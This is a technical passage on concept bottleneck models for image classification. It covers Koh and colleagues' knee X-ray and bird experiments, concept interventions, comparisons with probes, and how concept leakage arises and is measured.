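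A logit, log(p / (1 − p)), can take any value and is the number that the encoder computes before converting it to a probability, p. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 are almost equal, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9, so a linear head can respond to them differently. Koh and colleagues fed logits to the heads of their sequential and joint bird models. When they used probabilities instead in a joint model, its error in naming the species rose from 19.9 to 22.4 per cent, which they attributed to harder optimisation.

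A concept embedding model (CEM) represents each concept by a vector, that is, a list of m numbers. In the design by Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, the network computes two vectors from the image for each concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent". A scoring layer reads both and outputs a probability p, and the head receives the mixture

p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

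If v⁺ is (2, 1), v⁻ is (0, −1) and p is 0.7, the head receives (1.4, 0.4). If someone who knows that the wings are black corrects p to 1, the head receives (2, 1). Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues make these corrections at random during training, with a probability of 25 per cent for each concept, so that the head learns to handle them. In one of their bird experiments, 28 concepts had vectors of length 16, so the head received 448 numbers, compared with 28 in an ordinary CBM.

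Researchers disagree about whether this is still a bottleneck. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that all the information flows through concepts, because the concept labels help to train the vectors. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) classify CEMs as side-channel models. Their classification fits the definition of a CBM better, because only p has a name. The network computes v⁺ separately for each image, so the head can receive different vectors for two birds with black wings even after someone has set p to 1 for both.

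A hybrid adds unlabelled units to the bottleneck as an explicit side channel. These units learn from the task loss alone and can supply information that the concept list leaves out. However, Koh and colleagues warned that a direct path from input to output might carry its own information about a concept that a user is trying to correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues later found that interventions on hybrids had little effect on accuracy.

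A model can rely on a side channel even when it doesn't need one. Debot and Marra trained side-channel models to add two handwritten digits, with the digits as concepts. These concepts contain everything the task needs, yet models trained only for accuracy still relied heavily on the side channel. Changing the training loss can counteract this. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) compares side channels of 20 and 500 units. With ordinary training, interventions had a much weaker effect with the larger side channel, but they had a strong effect at both sizes when the loss also rewarded good predictions after concept corrections.

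### Koh and colleagues' two tasks

The founding study used knee X-rays and photographs of birds. The X-rays came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, which follows people who have or are at risk of knee arthritis. There were 36,369 observations of single knees from 4,172 patients, and no patient appeared in both the training and the test set. The task for the X-rays was to predict the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, a standard measure of osteoarthritis severity.

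The Initiative had assessed most of the other signs only in patients who ever reached grade 2 in either knee. Koh and colleagues therefore set the missing signs to zero and merged grades 0 and 1, since the concepts did not distinguish most X-rays with those grades. They kept 10 of the 18 available signs, dropping those absent from at least 95 per cent of the training X-rays.

The bird dataset, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species. One crowdworker per photograph had labelled 312 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. These labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow received it. They kept the 112 attributes that were present in at least 10 species after the vote.

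For both tasks, Koh and colleagues started from networks that had already learned general visual features from a large photo collection. The X-ray head was a small neural network with three layers, and the bird head was a single linear layer. They set λ to 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds, choosing the values that gave the best task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high.

The table gives their results on held-out images. X-ray errors are root mean squared errors, the square root of the average squared difference between the model's prediction and the radiologists' value. Grades run from 0 to 3. Each X-ray concept has a standard deviation of 1, so a model that always guessed the average would have a concept error of about 1.

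| Model | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.680 (probe) | 17.5% | 9.3% (probe) |
| Standard network without the narrow layer | 0.443 | – | 17.3% | – |
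| Multitask network | 0.425 | – | 16.2% | – |

On X-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential and joint models were slightly more accurate than the standard network. On bird photographs, the sequential model named the wrong species 24.3 per cent of the time, against 17.5 per cent for the standard network, so Koh and colleagues are generous in calling these results comparable too. Joint training closed most of this gap, which it could do only by changing the encoder to suit the task.

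The X-ray models also learned from less data. With about a quarter of the training set, a sequential CBM did as well as a standard network with all of it. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from linear regression. Let the input have d dimensions, let the k concepts be linear functions of the input plus noise of variance σ_C², and let the target be a linear function of the concepts plus noise of variance σ_Y². Excess error means the error beyond that of the best possible prediction from the input. With very many training examples, the excess error of an independent CBM divided by that of a standard model is at most

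((k/d) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

For 10 concepts, 1,000 input dimensions, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, this is 0.11 / 1.1, or one tenth. The advantage shrinks as the concepts become noisier. The derivation also assumes that the concept set is complete, meaning that the input affects the target only through the concepts. Many real tasks do not satisfy this assumption.

The bird concept error of about 3 per cent is measured against labels that describe species, not individual photographs. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) compared these majority-vote labels with the crowdworkers' original ones and found that they agree on only about 82 per cent of image–attribute pairs. Workers' mistakes account for some of the disagreement, but agreement rose only to about 84 per cent when the workers were certain. A model can match the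 species labels much more closely than that by recognising the species and assigning its typical attributes, including ones that the photograph does not show. The low error therefore shows that the encoder predicts what a species usually looks like, but it is weaker evidence that the encoder detects an attribute such as a curved beak in the image. This matters for many studies, because *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on CBMs since 2020 and found that 72 used CUB, while 6 used the knee X-rays.

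### Correcting concepts

Koh and colleagues measured how much interventions help by simulating an expert who always supplies the labelled concept value. On X-rays, they corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on separate validation data. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. A single radiologist had supplied most of the concept labels, so they took the result as a hint that a radiologist working with the model might outperform either alone. They added that only studies with real users could establish this.

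The independent model was slightly less accurate than the other two before any correction, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were correct. Its head was trained on true concept values, which are what an expert supplies when correcting the model. The sequential and joint heads were trained on the encoder's estimates, so the true values differed from the inputs they were trained on.

Joint training with too small a λ made interventions fail. When Koh and colleagues lowered λ from 1 to 0.01 on the X-rays, replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the grade error. The head had been trained on encoder values that no longer matched the radiologists' scale, so correct values made its predictions worse. Koh and colleagues chose 0.01 for the birds, so no single λ is safe for every dataset.

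For reasons that remain unexplained, replacing the three-layer X-ray head with a linear one left task and concept accuracy about the same but made interventions less effective, even in the independent model. Koh and colleagues concluded that accuracy alone does not predict how effective interventions will be.

Interventions on the bird task were more complicated. The sequential and joint heads took logits as input, and a true value of 1 corresponds to an infinite logit, so Koh and colleagues set the logit to its 95th percentile in the training data if the attribute was present and to its 5th percentile if it was absent. They also corrected related attributes together, because someone who reports a red wing has also ruled out a black one. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after several groups of corrections, and the independent model again gained the most. The joint model that passed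 probabilities instead of logits to its head was less accurate before corrections but responded better to them.

The number of corrections needed depends heavily on their order. Koh and colleagues corrected bird attributes in random order. Shin and colleagues found that halving the species error takes 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when starting with the attributes the encoder is least certain about. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that chooses which concepts to ask about for each image. It scores each concept by how uncertain the encoder is about it, how much the answer is likely to change the prediction, and what the answer costs to obtain. With five questions, accuracy was 5 to 10 per cent higher than with competing methods on birds, knee X-rays and chest X-rays.

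Shin and colleagues also found a flaw in the intervention procedure for birds. When a part of the bird was hidden, Koh and colleagues set its attributes to 0. A black tern with hidden wings still has black wings, but the head treats the 0 as evidence against that species. Shin and colleagues tested this procedure on photographs for which the encoder had already predicted every attribute correctly. Interventions should have changed nothing, but the species error rose to more than seven times its starting level.

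In tests by Shin and colleagues, correcting every attribute brought the bird error down to zero, but after the majority vote every species has its own fixed combination of 112 attributes, so supplying all of them in effect supplies the species. On SkinCon, a set of skin images in which patients with the same diagnosis can show different signs, the error was still about 29 per cent after every concept was corrected. For sequential and joint models on that dataset, interventions raised the average error. Shin and colleagues suspect that the concept list was too limited for the task, and that leakage may have been involved.

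Real experts also make mistakes, so Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues simulated wrong corrections on photographs of birds and celebrities. Hard and soft CBMs soon lost accuracy, while CEMs tolerated a few errors. The researchers suggest that even the vector for the wrong answer carries useful information about the task. This makes a CEM more robust to mistakes, but it also supports Debot and Marra's view that the vectors convey more than the named concept.

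### A test with changed backgrounds

Koh and colleagues also tested whether concepts protect a model from misleading correlations. They cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a new background, with one kind of place for each species. During training, for example, every black-billed cuckoo might appear on a forest path. They shuffled the pairings for the test, so the cuckoos might appear in a coffee shop instead.

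The standard network named the wrong species in 62.7 per cent of the test images, compared with 48.2 per cent for the joint and independent CBMs and 49.6 per cent for the sequential one. Koh and colleagues attribute the CBMs' advantage to species sharing attributes. Black wings, for example, occur in many species and so appeared against many backgrounds. The background was therefore a poor clue to wing colour, even though it was a perfect clue to the species.

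The protection was only partial. Concept errors were around 7 per cent, about twice the rate on the original photographs, and the CBMs still misidentified nearly half the birds. The result also does not carry over to every set of concepts. If an attribute had been correlated with one kind of background in the training data, as zebra crossings were with pedestrians in the earlier driving example, the encoder could have learned the background instead of the attribute. Koh and colleagues do not claim that CBMs are robust in general, and say that robustness depends on the concepts and on the kind of change.

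### The comparison with probes

To compare CBMs with the post-hoc approach, Koh and colleagues trained linear probes on their standard networks. For the X-rays, they tried several layers and reported the best. The probe's average concept error was 0.68, against 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On birds it was 0.09 against 0.03. Most bird attributes are absent from most species, so a model can get a low error by usually predicting "absent". The F1 score, which gives no credit for correct "absent" answers, also showed a clear gap, with 0.77 for the probe and 0.92 for the CBM. They also probed a self-explaining neural network, a design that encourages readable features without using concept labels. Its concept error on X-rays was also 0.68.

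Koh and colleagues conclude that training on concepts helps if people know in advance which ones they need. The results support that advice but do not show that a bottleneck links a network to concepts better than a probe does, because the probed networks had never been trained on concept labels. Those labels could adjust only the probe's weights, while in the CBMs they had shaped the layers that extract features from the image. The comparison therefore measures what concept training adds to a network, and a probe may score poorly because a network trained only on grades had not learned much about bone spurs.

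A sequential encoder learns from concept labels alone, before the task head exists, so it is a concept classifier. Its concept errors, 0.527 on X-rays and 3.4 per cent on birds, were about the same as the joint model's, so routing the task prediction through the concepts evidently did not account for the joint model's concept accuracy.

Between the probe and the bottleneck lies the multitask network. It learns to predict concepts and task from shared layers, but the final prediction does not pass through the concept values:

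ĉ ← shared layers → ŷ

In the multitask network, replacing a value in ĉ leaves ŷ unchanged because ŷ is not computed from ĉ. In Koh and colleagues' tests, this network had the lowest species error, 16.2 per cent, compared with 17.5 for the standard network and 19.9 for the joint CBM. Training on concept labels thus improved species prediction, but routing everything through 112 concept values raised the error by more than the labels had lowered it. On X-rays, the errors of the multitask and joint models differed by no more than the variation between training runs. Koh and colleagues did not report how accurately the multitask network predicted concepts.

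In *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) measured concept predictions on other data by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random example with the concept above a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Data | Probe on a standard network | Multitask network | Joint CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.716 | 0.784 | 0.837 |
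| Animal photographs | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.993 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.743 | 0.748 | 0.744 |

On the synthetic data, the multitask network falls about halfway between the other two. Part of its remaining deficit may come from having less labelled data, since Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned it on a small validation set but trained the CBM on the full training set. On the photographs and chest X-rays, the three are nearly equal. The CBM still does better on chest X-rays when measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which gives more weight to rare findings. It scores 0.224, against 0.187 for the multitask network and 0.170 for the probe. The large gaps that Koh and colleagues found therefore do not appear on every dataset.

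They also argued that probes do not allow interventions, because it is unclear how to edit the activations to change only one concept. Laguna and colleagues developed a method that trains a probe, searches for activations close to the original ones that make the probe output the corrected concept values, and passes them to the rest of the network. On synthetic data with a complete concept set, these corrections helped a standard network, though much less than they helped a CBM. On chest X-rays, the corrections did not help the standard network until Laguna and colleagues fine-tuned its later layers to respond to them. The fine-tuned network then gained more from corrections than the CBM did.

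The method has the same weaknesses as the probe. If the probe's direction encodes both pedestrians and stripes, the edit changes both. In a CBM, the expert replaces a single number, and the head gets no other information about that concept unless other concept values also encode it.

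## What concept leakage is and why it happens

In the earlier driving example, the values 0.9 and 0.8 both meant "pedestrian ahead", but the difference between them also encoded whether the road was wet. Leakage is any information in a concept's representation beyond what the true concept value contains.

### Two forms of leakage

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the usual short definition: a bottleneck leaks when its concept layer passes on information about the target that the concept labels do not contain. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, write this as a conditional mutual information. Let Y be the task label, C the true values of all the concepts, and Ĉ the values that the model computes:

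I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C)

The bottleneck leaks if the model's values reduce the uncertainty about the label for someone who already knows every true concept value.

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines two forms of leakage for a single concept i.

- *Task leakage* means that I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y), so the model's value for the concept contains more information about the task label than the true value does. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that raises its score for the class "male" by encoding the name of a basketball team in its value for "young".
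- *Inter-concept leakage* means that I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ), so the value for concept i contains more information about another concept, j, than the true value of i does. Birds with black wings often have black tails, so an honest value for "black wings" also says something about the tail. Only the excess counts as leakage.

Leakage is different from concept error, though the two can occur together. An encoder that mislabels bone spurs at random in one knee out of ten makes errors but leaks nothing, because its mistakes are unrelated to anything else. If an encoder instead outputs 0.90 for spurs in mild cases and 0.99 for spurs in severe ones, its predictions are always right after rounding, but they leak the severity. Both happen if an encoder reports a spur in every severely arthritic knee that lacks one, because its mistakes then carry information about the grade.

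### An example with a missing concept

Suppose a knee counts as "severe" if it has at least two of three signs: a spur, narrowing and calcification. Each sign occurs in half of all knees, independently of the others. The designers of a CBM have labels for spurs and narrowing but not for calcification.

The true values of the two labelled signs determine the label when both signs are present or both are absent. In the other half of knees, exactly one is present, so the label depends on calcification and a model that has only the two labelled signs can do no better than guess. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 = 75 per cent. The AUROC is also limited, because half of the severe knees and half of the others have exactly one labelled sign, so a random pair of one severe and one non-severe knee is tied a quarter of the time. A tie counts as half a success, so the AUROC cannot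 exceed 1 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

Now suppose the encoder outputs 0.01 for an absent sign. For a present sign, it outputs 0.99 if the X-ray also shows calcification and 0.90 otherwise. The head adds the two values and outputs "severe" if the sum is above 0.95.

| Labelled signs present | Calcification | Correct label | Model's values | Sum | Sum of true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Severe | 0.99, 0.99 | 1.98 | 2 |
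| Both | No | Severe | 0.90, 0.90 | 1.80 | 2 |
| One | Yes | Severe | 0.99, 0.01 | 1.00 | 1 |
| One | No | Not severe | 0.90, 0.01 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Neither | Yes or no | Not severe | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

This model grades every knee correctly, and all its concept values are correct after rounding. The true concept values leave an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the label, and the model's values remove all of it, so the bottleneck leaks 0.5 bits. For the spur alone, the true value contains 0.19 bits of information about severity, and the model's value contains 0.34. A doctor who reads the rounded concepts sees the same explanation for the third and fourth rows, although the model grades those knees differently.

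An intervention destroys the leaked information. Suppose a radiologist examines a knee that has a spur, no narrowing and no calcification. The model gives 0.90 for the spur and 0.01 for narrowing, and correctly answers "not severe". She confirms the spur by setting its value to 1. The sum rises to 1.01 and the answer changes to "severe", because she has overwritten the only indication that calcification was absent. If she enters the true values for every knee, the model misclassifies every knee that has only one labelled sign and no calcification. These are a quarter of all knees, so accuracy drops from 100 to 75 per cent.

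### Why joint training rewards leakage

Joint training minimises the task loss plus λ times the concept loss. In the example, each loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. An encoder that always outputs 0.99 for a present sign and 0.01 for an absent one has a concept loss of 0.02 per knee. Its task loss is 0.35, because the head can do no better than chance on half of the knees. The leaking encoder has a higher concept loss, 0.07, but a head that responds steeply around the threshold can bring the task loss close to zero. At λ = 1, the total loss is 0.37 without leakage and 0.07 with it.

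Leakage still gives a lower total loss for any λ below about 7. Raising λ further does not necessarily remove it, because an encoder that used 0.98 and 0.99 instead of 0.90 and 0.99 would still achieve a lower total loss by leaking, up to a λ of about 68. In practice, training noise and the head's limited sensitivity to small differences keep the gap between the two values from shrinking indefinitely.

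Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the same trade-off with cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. The encoder can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats, and do the reverse for dogs. This raises the concept loss slightly but lowers the task loss a great deal, because the head can use the difference to tell cats from dogs even though both have the same concept labels.

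Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed how large this effect can be on real data. They used the same knee X-rays and λ of 1 as Koh and colleagues, but gave each model a bottleneck of only one of the ten concepts, covering each concept in turn. They compared each model with a "concept oracle", a predictor that receives the radiologists' true value for the same concept. The table gives the errors in the arthritis grade.

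| Model | One concept (range over the ten) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| Concept oracle | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

With all ten concepts, the oracle is far more accurate than any of the models, because the true signs almost determine the grade and the encoders make mistakes. With a single concept, the joint model beats the oracle every time, even though it only estimates the sign that the oracle is given exactly. It also does nearly as well as a joint model with ten concepts. A single unrounded number can encode an estimate of the grade itself. Margeloiu and colleagues conclude that the joint model in effect has no concept bottleneck, though they acknowledge that the result depends on λ.

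They also compared which concepts the bird models relied on for their predictions. Concept importance in the sequential model agreed moderately with that in the oracle (R² = 0.47), and the joint model agreed less (R² = 0.24). An ornithologist who used the joint model to learn which attributes distinguish two species could therefore be misled, even if the model identified both species correctly.

Margeloiu and colleagues consider the sequential and independent models similar to the oracle, and explain that training does not reward these models' encoders for learning the task. Their results cast some doubt on this for the sequential model. Its error was no higher than the oracle's for any of the ten concepts, and for one concept it was 0.61, compared with 0.70 for the oracle. An encoder trained without task labels should not improve on the true concept value unless its output contains extra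 information.

### Leakage without joint training

Mahinpei and colleagues traced the extra information to soft concept values. An encoder computes a soft value from a weighted sum of activations, p = σ(w · h + b). The sum is zero on the decision boundary, where p = 0.5. Its magnitude is proportional to the distance from the boundary, and its sign gives the side. Because the logit of p equals the sum, a soft value records both the distance and the side, while the true concept value gives only the side. Any other property that varies with the distance leaks too, whether or not training rewarded it.

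*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with four clusters of points in a plane. A horizontal line separates points with the concept from points without it. The soft values below assume that the weighted sum equals a point's height above that line.

| Concept | Task label | Height of the cluster's centre | Soft value |
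|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | 0 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Absent | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Present | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Present | 1 | 2 | 0.88 |

Knowing whether the concept is present does not help to predict the label, because each label is equally common with and without the concept. The soft values nevertheless separate all four clusters. In Lockhart and colleagues' tests, a classifier was right 86 per cent of the time when it received soft values from an encoder trained only on the concept, and half the time when those values were rounded.

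Mahinpei and colleagues produced the same effect with images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is 4" and "is 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test data, so both concepts were false for every image. They trained the encoder first and the head afterwards. With the true concept values, the head could only have guessed at random, with 50 per cent accuracy, but it reached 69 per cent.

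The encoder's outputs preserved part of the layout of the data. The values for "is 4" and "is 5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even with 86 per cent accuracy. When Lockhart and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got 67 per cent accuracy with soft values and 50 per cent with rounded ones. They also ran it with no digits removed. The true values then identify one digit in five and leave the rest to chance, which limits accuracy to 60 per cent. Rounded values reached 60 per cent and soft values reached 64 per cent.

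Leakage affects what people can learn about the world from a CBM. Mahinpei and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts Parkinson's disease from a value for "increased tremors". Even if that value predicts the disease well, tremors themselves may not, because the value may contain other information from the patient's movements.

Leakage can occur even when the concepts have no meaning. Mahinpei and colleagues drew random flat boundaries through the space of pixel values and defined each "concept" by which side of a boundary an image fell on. The task was again to tell odd digits from even ones, this time using 0, 1, 6 and 7. They trained one set of heads on the concepts' true binary values and another on an encoder's soft predictions of those values.

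| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard values (%) | Accuracy with soft values (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8 | 59.2 |
| 2 | 65.3 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 72.2 | 80.6 |
| 10 | 73.3 | 82.7 |
| 50 | 78.2 | 89.7 |
| 100 | 78.3 | 92.4 |

A network with access to all the pixels reached 99 per cent. Mahinpei and colleagues take the first column of results as evidence that even hard concepts carry more information than people intend, which is a fair warning about long concept lists. The true values of the random concepts contain that information themselves, so it is not leakage as Makonnen and colleagues define it. Under their definition, the leakage is the extra accuracy in the second column, which grows from 3 to 14 points.

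Soft values can also legitimately express uncertainty, but the formal definition of leakage makes no exception for this. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' artificial datasets, the concept is impossible to determine for every point with label 0 and obvious for every point with label 1. The true concept again gives no information about the label, but the encoder's uncertainty almost determines it. Soft values gave 99.7 per cent accuracy, and rounded values gave 52 per cent. The formula I(Y; Ĉ | C) counts this gain as leakage, but Lockhart and colleagues consider it useful information about uncertainty and want to preserve it. Similarly, if a hospital used a portable X-ray machine that took blurrier images for its sickest patients, a value of 0.7 that accurately reflected the blur would also contain information about how ill the patient was.

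### Missing concepts, spare units and decorrelation

The example of the three knee signs is modelled on another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues. They drew three independent random numbers for each data point and computed seven input features from them. Each of the three concepts was whether one of the numbers was positive, and the label was whether at least two were positive. A network that received the true values of two of the concepts reached the expected AUROC of 0.875 and 75 per cent accuracy. A jointly trained CBM with only those two concepts reached an AUROC of 0.999.

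To find the missing information, they tested how well each of the two concept values predicted the third concept. The AUROC was about 0.75 for both, compared with 0.5 for a value without leakage. A code like the one for calcification would also produce 0.75 if it shifted the values for absent signs too, for example by using 0.90 or 0.99 for "present" and 0.01 or 0.10 for "absent". When two data points differ in the third concept, the first concept can be present or absent in each, which gives four equally likely combinations. The point with the third concept has the higher number in three of them.

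Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled third unit to the bottleneck for the missing concept and jointly trained the model again, but the new unit did not reliably learn the concept. Its AUROC for the concept averaged 0.4 and varied widely between training runs, while the two named units still predicted the concept with an AUROC of nearly 0.7. The loss rewards information that reaches the head, regardless of which unit carries it.

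Some leakage remained even when all three concepts had labels and together gave the head enough information for its task. Each unit predicted its own concept almost perfectly, but it also predicted the other two with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.67, even though the concepts were independent.

The researchers then tested concept whitening, a method that removes the correlations between the dimensions of a layer and rotates the layer so that examples of each named concept score highest on their own axis. The task was to decide whether a digit from 1 to 6 was less than 4. The named concepts were "is 1" and "is 2", but not "is 3". The finished model passed the method's standard checks, but a small network given only one of the whitened dimensions could still predict any of the three concepts with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 83 per cent for always answering "no".

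Two weaknesses explain this result. First, the standard checks use one summary number per dimension, but each dimension is a grid of activations, and the later layers can use the whole grid. Second, removing correlation does not make two quantities independent. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, X and X² have a correlation of zero, although X determines X². The whitened model's weights were also misleading. The "is 1" dimension had a weight of 0.874 and the "is 2" dimension had 0.056, although both concepts matter equally to the task.

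### What makes leakage more likely

A low λ penalises leakage only slightly, because distorted concept values then add little to the total loss. In Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with a missing concept, the model's accuracy stayed above 90 per cent for every λ up to 0.1, well over the 75 per cent possible with the two true concepts alone. With a large λ, the model became much less accurate than an ordinary network.

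The form of the concept values limits how much can leak. A hard value that is always correct can carry only the concept, whereas a real number can also carry a distance, and a vector can carry many more details. In one of Mahinpei and colleagues' artificial tasks, the true concepts allowed 74.5 per cent accuracy. A sequential model that passed probabilities to the head reached 89.5 per cent, and one that passed unrestricted scores reached 95.9 per cent. Probabilities blur the differences between large scores, which leaves less information to leak.

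Missing concepts create something worth leaking. The encoder computes Ĉ from the input X, so the bottleneck can never leak more about the label than the input adds to the true concepts:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) ≤ I(Y; X | C)

The right-hand side is zero when the concept set is complete, and *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) links task leakage to cases where it is above zero. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such cases are the norm, because labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need.

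Leakage between concepts can occur even when the concept set is complete, and a task head that is too simple can encourage it. Suppose the label is "yes" if a knee has exactly one of two signs, a spur or narrowing. The two concepts determine the label, but a head that can only add up weighted values and apply a threshold gets at most three of the four combinations right when given the true values. Joint training can overcome this limit by changing the encoder. In the next table, the head answers "yes" if the sum is above 1.2.

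| Spur | Narrowing | Correct label | Model's values | Sum | Sum of true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | No | 0.55, 0.55 | 1.10 | 2 |
| Present | Absent | Yes | 0.99, 0.40 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Absent | Present | Yes | 0.40, 0.99 | 1.39 | 1 |
| Absent | Absent | No | 0.01, 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 |

All the values round correctly and every answer is right. But the value for "spur" now also encodes whether there is narrowing, so it leaks a full bit about another concept. The encoder has in effect computed the part of the task that the head could not. Values near 0.5 have a high concept loss, so joint training favours this particular code only when λ is low.

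If a radiologist enters the true values for every knee in this example, the head answers correctly only when both signs are absent. With equally common combinations, accuracy falls from 100 to 25 per cent, well below guessing. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) similarly explains that correct interventions can harm a leaking model because they put only the intended information into the concepts. That paper defines leakage as accuracy beyond what the best possible predictor could achieve with the true concepts. By this definition the model in the table does not leak, because the best possible predictor is also right every time. I(Y; Ĉ | C) is also zero, and only the comparison for each single concept reveals the problem.

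Havasi and colleagues add another cause, which is that most encoders predict each concept separately and so cannot express that "fur" and "scales" exclude each other. For an unclear animal, the encoder might output 0.5 for both. A head with soft inputs can learn that this pair of values means "one or the other", but a model that samples a separate yes or no for each concept will sometimes give the animal both or neither. Part of the advantage of soft values therefore comes from relationships between concepts that the encoder cannot convey any other way.

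### Where in the image the concept values come from

Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output, to examine which pixels the concept values depend on. They tested bird photographs for which the models had predicted the concepts correctly. For "wing pattern", the maps highlighted the whole bird. For "leg color", none of three mapping methods highlighted the leg. Joint and independent models gave similar results, so joint training cannot be the only cause.

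These maps concern a different defect from leakage. An encoder can compute "leg color" from the beak and still give the correct rounded value for every photograph, in which case that value contains no information beyond the true concept. Margeloiu and colleagues also warn that existing saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks well. The majority-vote bird labels probably also contributed to their results, because an encoder can match those labels by recognising the species.

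In *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested this explanation with images of three playing cards. The concepts were the individual cards, and the task was to name the poker hand. In one version they dealt the cards at random. In another, each type of hand always consisted of the same three cards, much as each bird species always has the same attributes. The encoders identified the cards with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy in both versions.

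With random cards, 70 to 80 per cent of the positive contributions for most concepts came from the correct card. With fixed hands, most concepts drew on the wrong parts of the image. The two and four of hearts always appeared together, for example, so the encoder could not learn from the labels which was which. Concepts also leaked into each other with fixed hands. The value for "four of clubs" accurately predicted the six and nine of diamonds, cards that never appeared in the same hand.

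Furby and colleagues conclude that an ordinary CBM can learn to use the right evidence if the concept labels are accurate and the concepts occur in many combinations. Their results on real images are weaker. On chest X-rays with separate labels for each image, even the best concepts had less than 40 per cent of their positive contributions inside the areas radiologists outlined.

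## How leakage is measured and why accuracy hides it

Researchers usually judge a CBM by its concept accuracy and its task accuracy, but neither reliably indicates leakage. Concept accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 each value falls, so it ignores the difference between 0.90 and 0.99. Task accuracy tends to rise when information leaks, which makes a leaking model look better.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models that have nearly identical accuracy but behave differently. It uses three artificial datasets: a version of Mahinpei and colleagues' three-concept task, dSprites (images of simple shapes) and 3dshapes (images of an object against a coloured floor and wall). Its intervention score is the accuracy of a head trained on true concepts minus the accuracy of the model's own head when given them.

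| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Intervention score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three concepts | Soft, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.000 |
| Three concepts | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.995 | 0.991 | 0.301 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 5 | 0.993 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| dSprites | Logit, λ = 0.5 | 0.992 | 0.965 | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | Soft, λ = 0.01 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.674 |

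On 3dshapes, a head trained on true concepts is always right, but the last model's accuracy falls from 100 to about 33 per cent when someone replaces its concept values with the correct ones, even though every value was already correct after rounding. Concept AUROC, which uses the unrounded values, was also 1.000 for both 3dshapes models.

Low concept accuracy is still a useful warning of leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) found that poorly detected concepts in its jointly trained models leaked significantly more information about the task than well-detected ones.

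### Comparing a model with the best possible predictor

If a model is more accurate than its concepts allow, it must be using something else. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* turns this into a measure:

Λ = max(model's accuracy − best possible accuracy from the true concepts, 0)

In the earlier example of severe knees, a model using only the two labelled signs can reach at most 75 per cent accuracy, so a model that grades every knee correctly has a surplus of 25 percentage points.

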